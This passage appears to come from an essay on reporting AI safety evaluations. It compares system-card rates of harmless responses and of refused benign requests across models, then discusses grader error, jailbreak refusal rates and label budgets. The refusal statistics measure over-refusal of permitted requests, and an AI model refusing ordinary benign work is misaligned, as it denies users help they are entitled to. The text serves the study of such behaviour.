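Large developers publish a system card, a report on a model's tests, with most major releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, gives absolute rates for harmful and benign requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. These are the results for four models, on the API without a system prompt and on the consumer site Claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions:

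| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, Claude.ai | Benign requests refused, API | Benign requests refused, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% ± 0.73 | 99.53% ± 0.08 | 0% | 0.34% ± 0.06 |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% ± 0.16 | 98.54% ± 0.14 | 0.09% ± 0.02 | 0.47% ± 0.08 |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% ± 0.15 | 99.20% ± 0.07 | 0.59% ± 0.05 | 1.54% ± 0.10 |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% ± 0.21 | 99.54% ± 0.07 | 0.01% ± 0.01 | 0.59% ± 0.08 |

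This is better than what most papers on preference methods report. Readers can see both kinds of error for each model and calculate any relative change. They can also see how much the system prompt matters. On the API, Fable 5.1 gave harmful responses to 5.3% of harmful requests and Opus 5 to 3.7%. On Claude.ai the order reverses, with 0.5% for Fable 5.1 and 1.5% for Opus 5. Academic researchers who test two models without a system prompt could therefore choose the wrong model for a product that uses one.

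The ± figures are harder to interpret because they aren't defined in the tables or captions. If they were simple 95% intervals for a share, Fable 5.1's API result would come from about 3,600 responses and Opus 5's from about 53,000, which would be odd for the same test, so they may include some other source of variation. The API gap between the two models is 1.67 points, more than twice their combined ± of 0.75, so it is probably not sampling noise, whether the ± is a standard error or a 95% interval.

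Grader error could still account for some of that gap. Anthropic describes the grading as deliberately conservative, and most of the gap to Opus 5 comes from requests about illegal substances. In one such case, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but then explained how to make an injection safer. The grader flagged many such responses for their procedural detail, even though they discouraged drug use. The section on harmful requests doesn't report the grader's sensitivity or specificity, so we can't tell how much of the gap a less strict grader would remove.

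The card identifies the policy areas behind this gap and reports results for long conversations separately by risk area. On the API, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 99.90% of single harmful requests about child safety, but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% (±6 points) of longer conversations. The two tests use different criteria, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but a reader still shouldn't infer the second from the first. The card covers severity only in written comments from Anthropic's policy experts, who found that Fable 5.1 still declined the most clearly harmful requests about as well as the earlier Mythos 5.

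OpenAI reports GPT-6 Astra's gain in cybersecurity as two absolute rates. On OpenAI's own set of jailbreak tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of requests not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI gives no interval alongside these rates, and readers would also need the refusal rates for legitimate security requests.

OpenAI makes the broader claim in its overview of Astra's safety that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones. This is at least the right kind of claim, and OpenAI has metrics for both parts. It says its automatic grader checks whether a response is unsafe and whether the model complied with a benign request. To verify the claim, a reader would need both rates for both models, and the grader's error on each.

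OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also contains a good example of weakening a claim. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the section on alignment tests to say that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The revision also clarifies which tests OpenAI built after training. Papers on preference methods should include this information too, because a test that existed before training may have influenced the training.

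### What a small budget can support

Many of the nine items are free. Any group can name its baseline and tie rule, print the judge's instructions and publish the individual verdicts. A style test is nearly free, since Zhou and colleagues spent less than $10 on API calls for their whole experiment with eight judges. Repeated training runs and human labels are harder for a university group, which can't match a large developer's resources. Three runs cost three times as much as one, and human labels take time and money.

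Human labels are the harder part. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels are enough to bring the 95% interval for a corrected rate below 10 points in width. That example is unusually favourable because the corrected rate is 0, so the interval can only extend upwards. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and it passes 30% of responses, as it would if every response were wrong. If it passed 70%, the corrected rate would be 67%, and their variance formula would require about 540 labels for the same width, split equally between right and wrong responses.

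Comparing two models takes twice as many labels if each model needs its own set. Sharing one set would avoid this, but as Fiedler points out, researchers need labels for both models to find out whether sharing is justified. Sharing therefore saves labels only in later evaluations with the same judge and models.

For a large gain, the easiest solution is to have a person, rather than a judge model, label the responses to harmful prompts. A group could draw 150 prompts from a benchmark unrelated to its training data, generate one response per prompt with each model, and shuffle the 300 responses so that the annotator can't see which model wrote them. At a minute per response, labelling takes five hours. If the two models get different labels on 20% of the prompts, this test has an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 10 percentage points. A second person should label some of the responses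 independently. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, this overlap was 40 of 145 items.

The same group can use a judge model to count refusals of benign prompts, because those counts depend much less on the judge. With one training run per method, the group could report both refusal rates and that one model gave fewer harmful responses than the other on prompts of this kind. It couldn't claim that its method is generally safer, or say anything about rare harms.

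The objection about cost is stronger for small gains. Detecting a 2-point gain under the same assumptions takes about 3,900 prompts, or 7,800 labels, which would take 130 hours. A calibrated judge can reduce this work, but often by less than half. A group without the money for this can still publish its method and say that any gain was too small for its test to detect.
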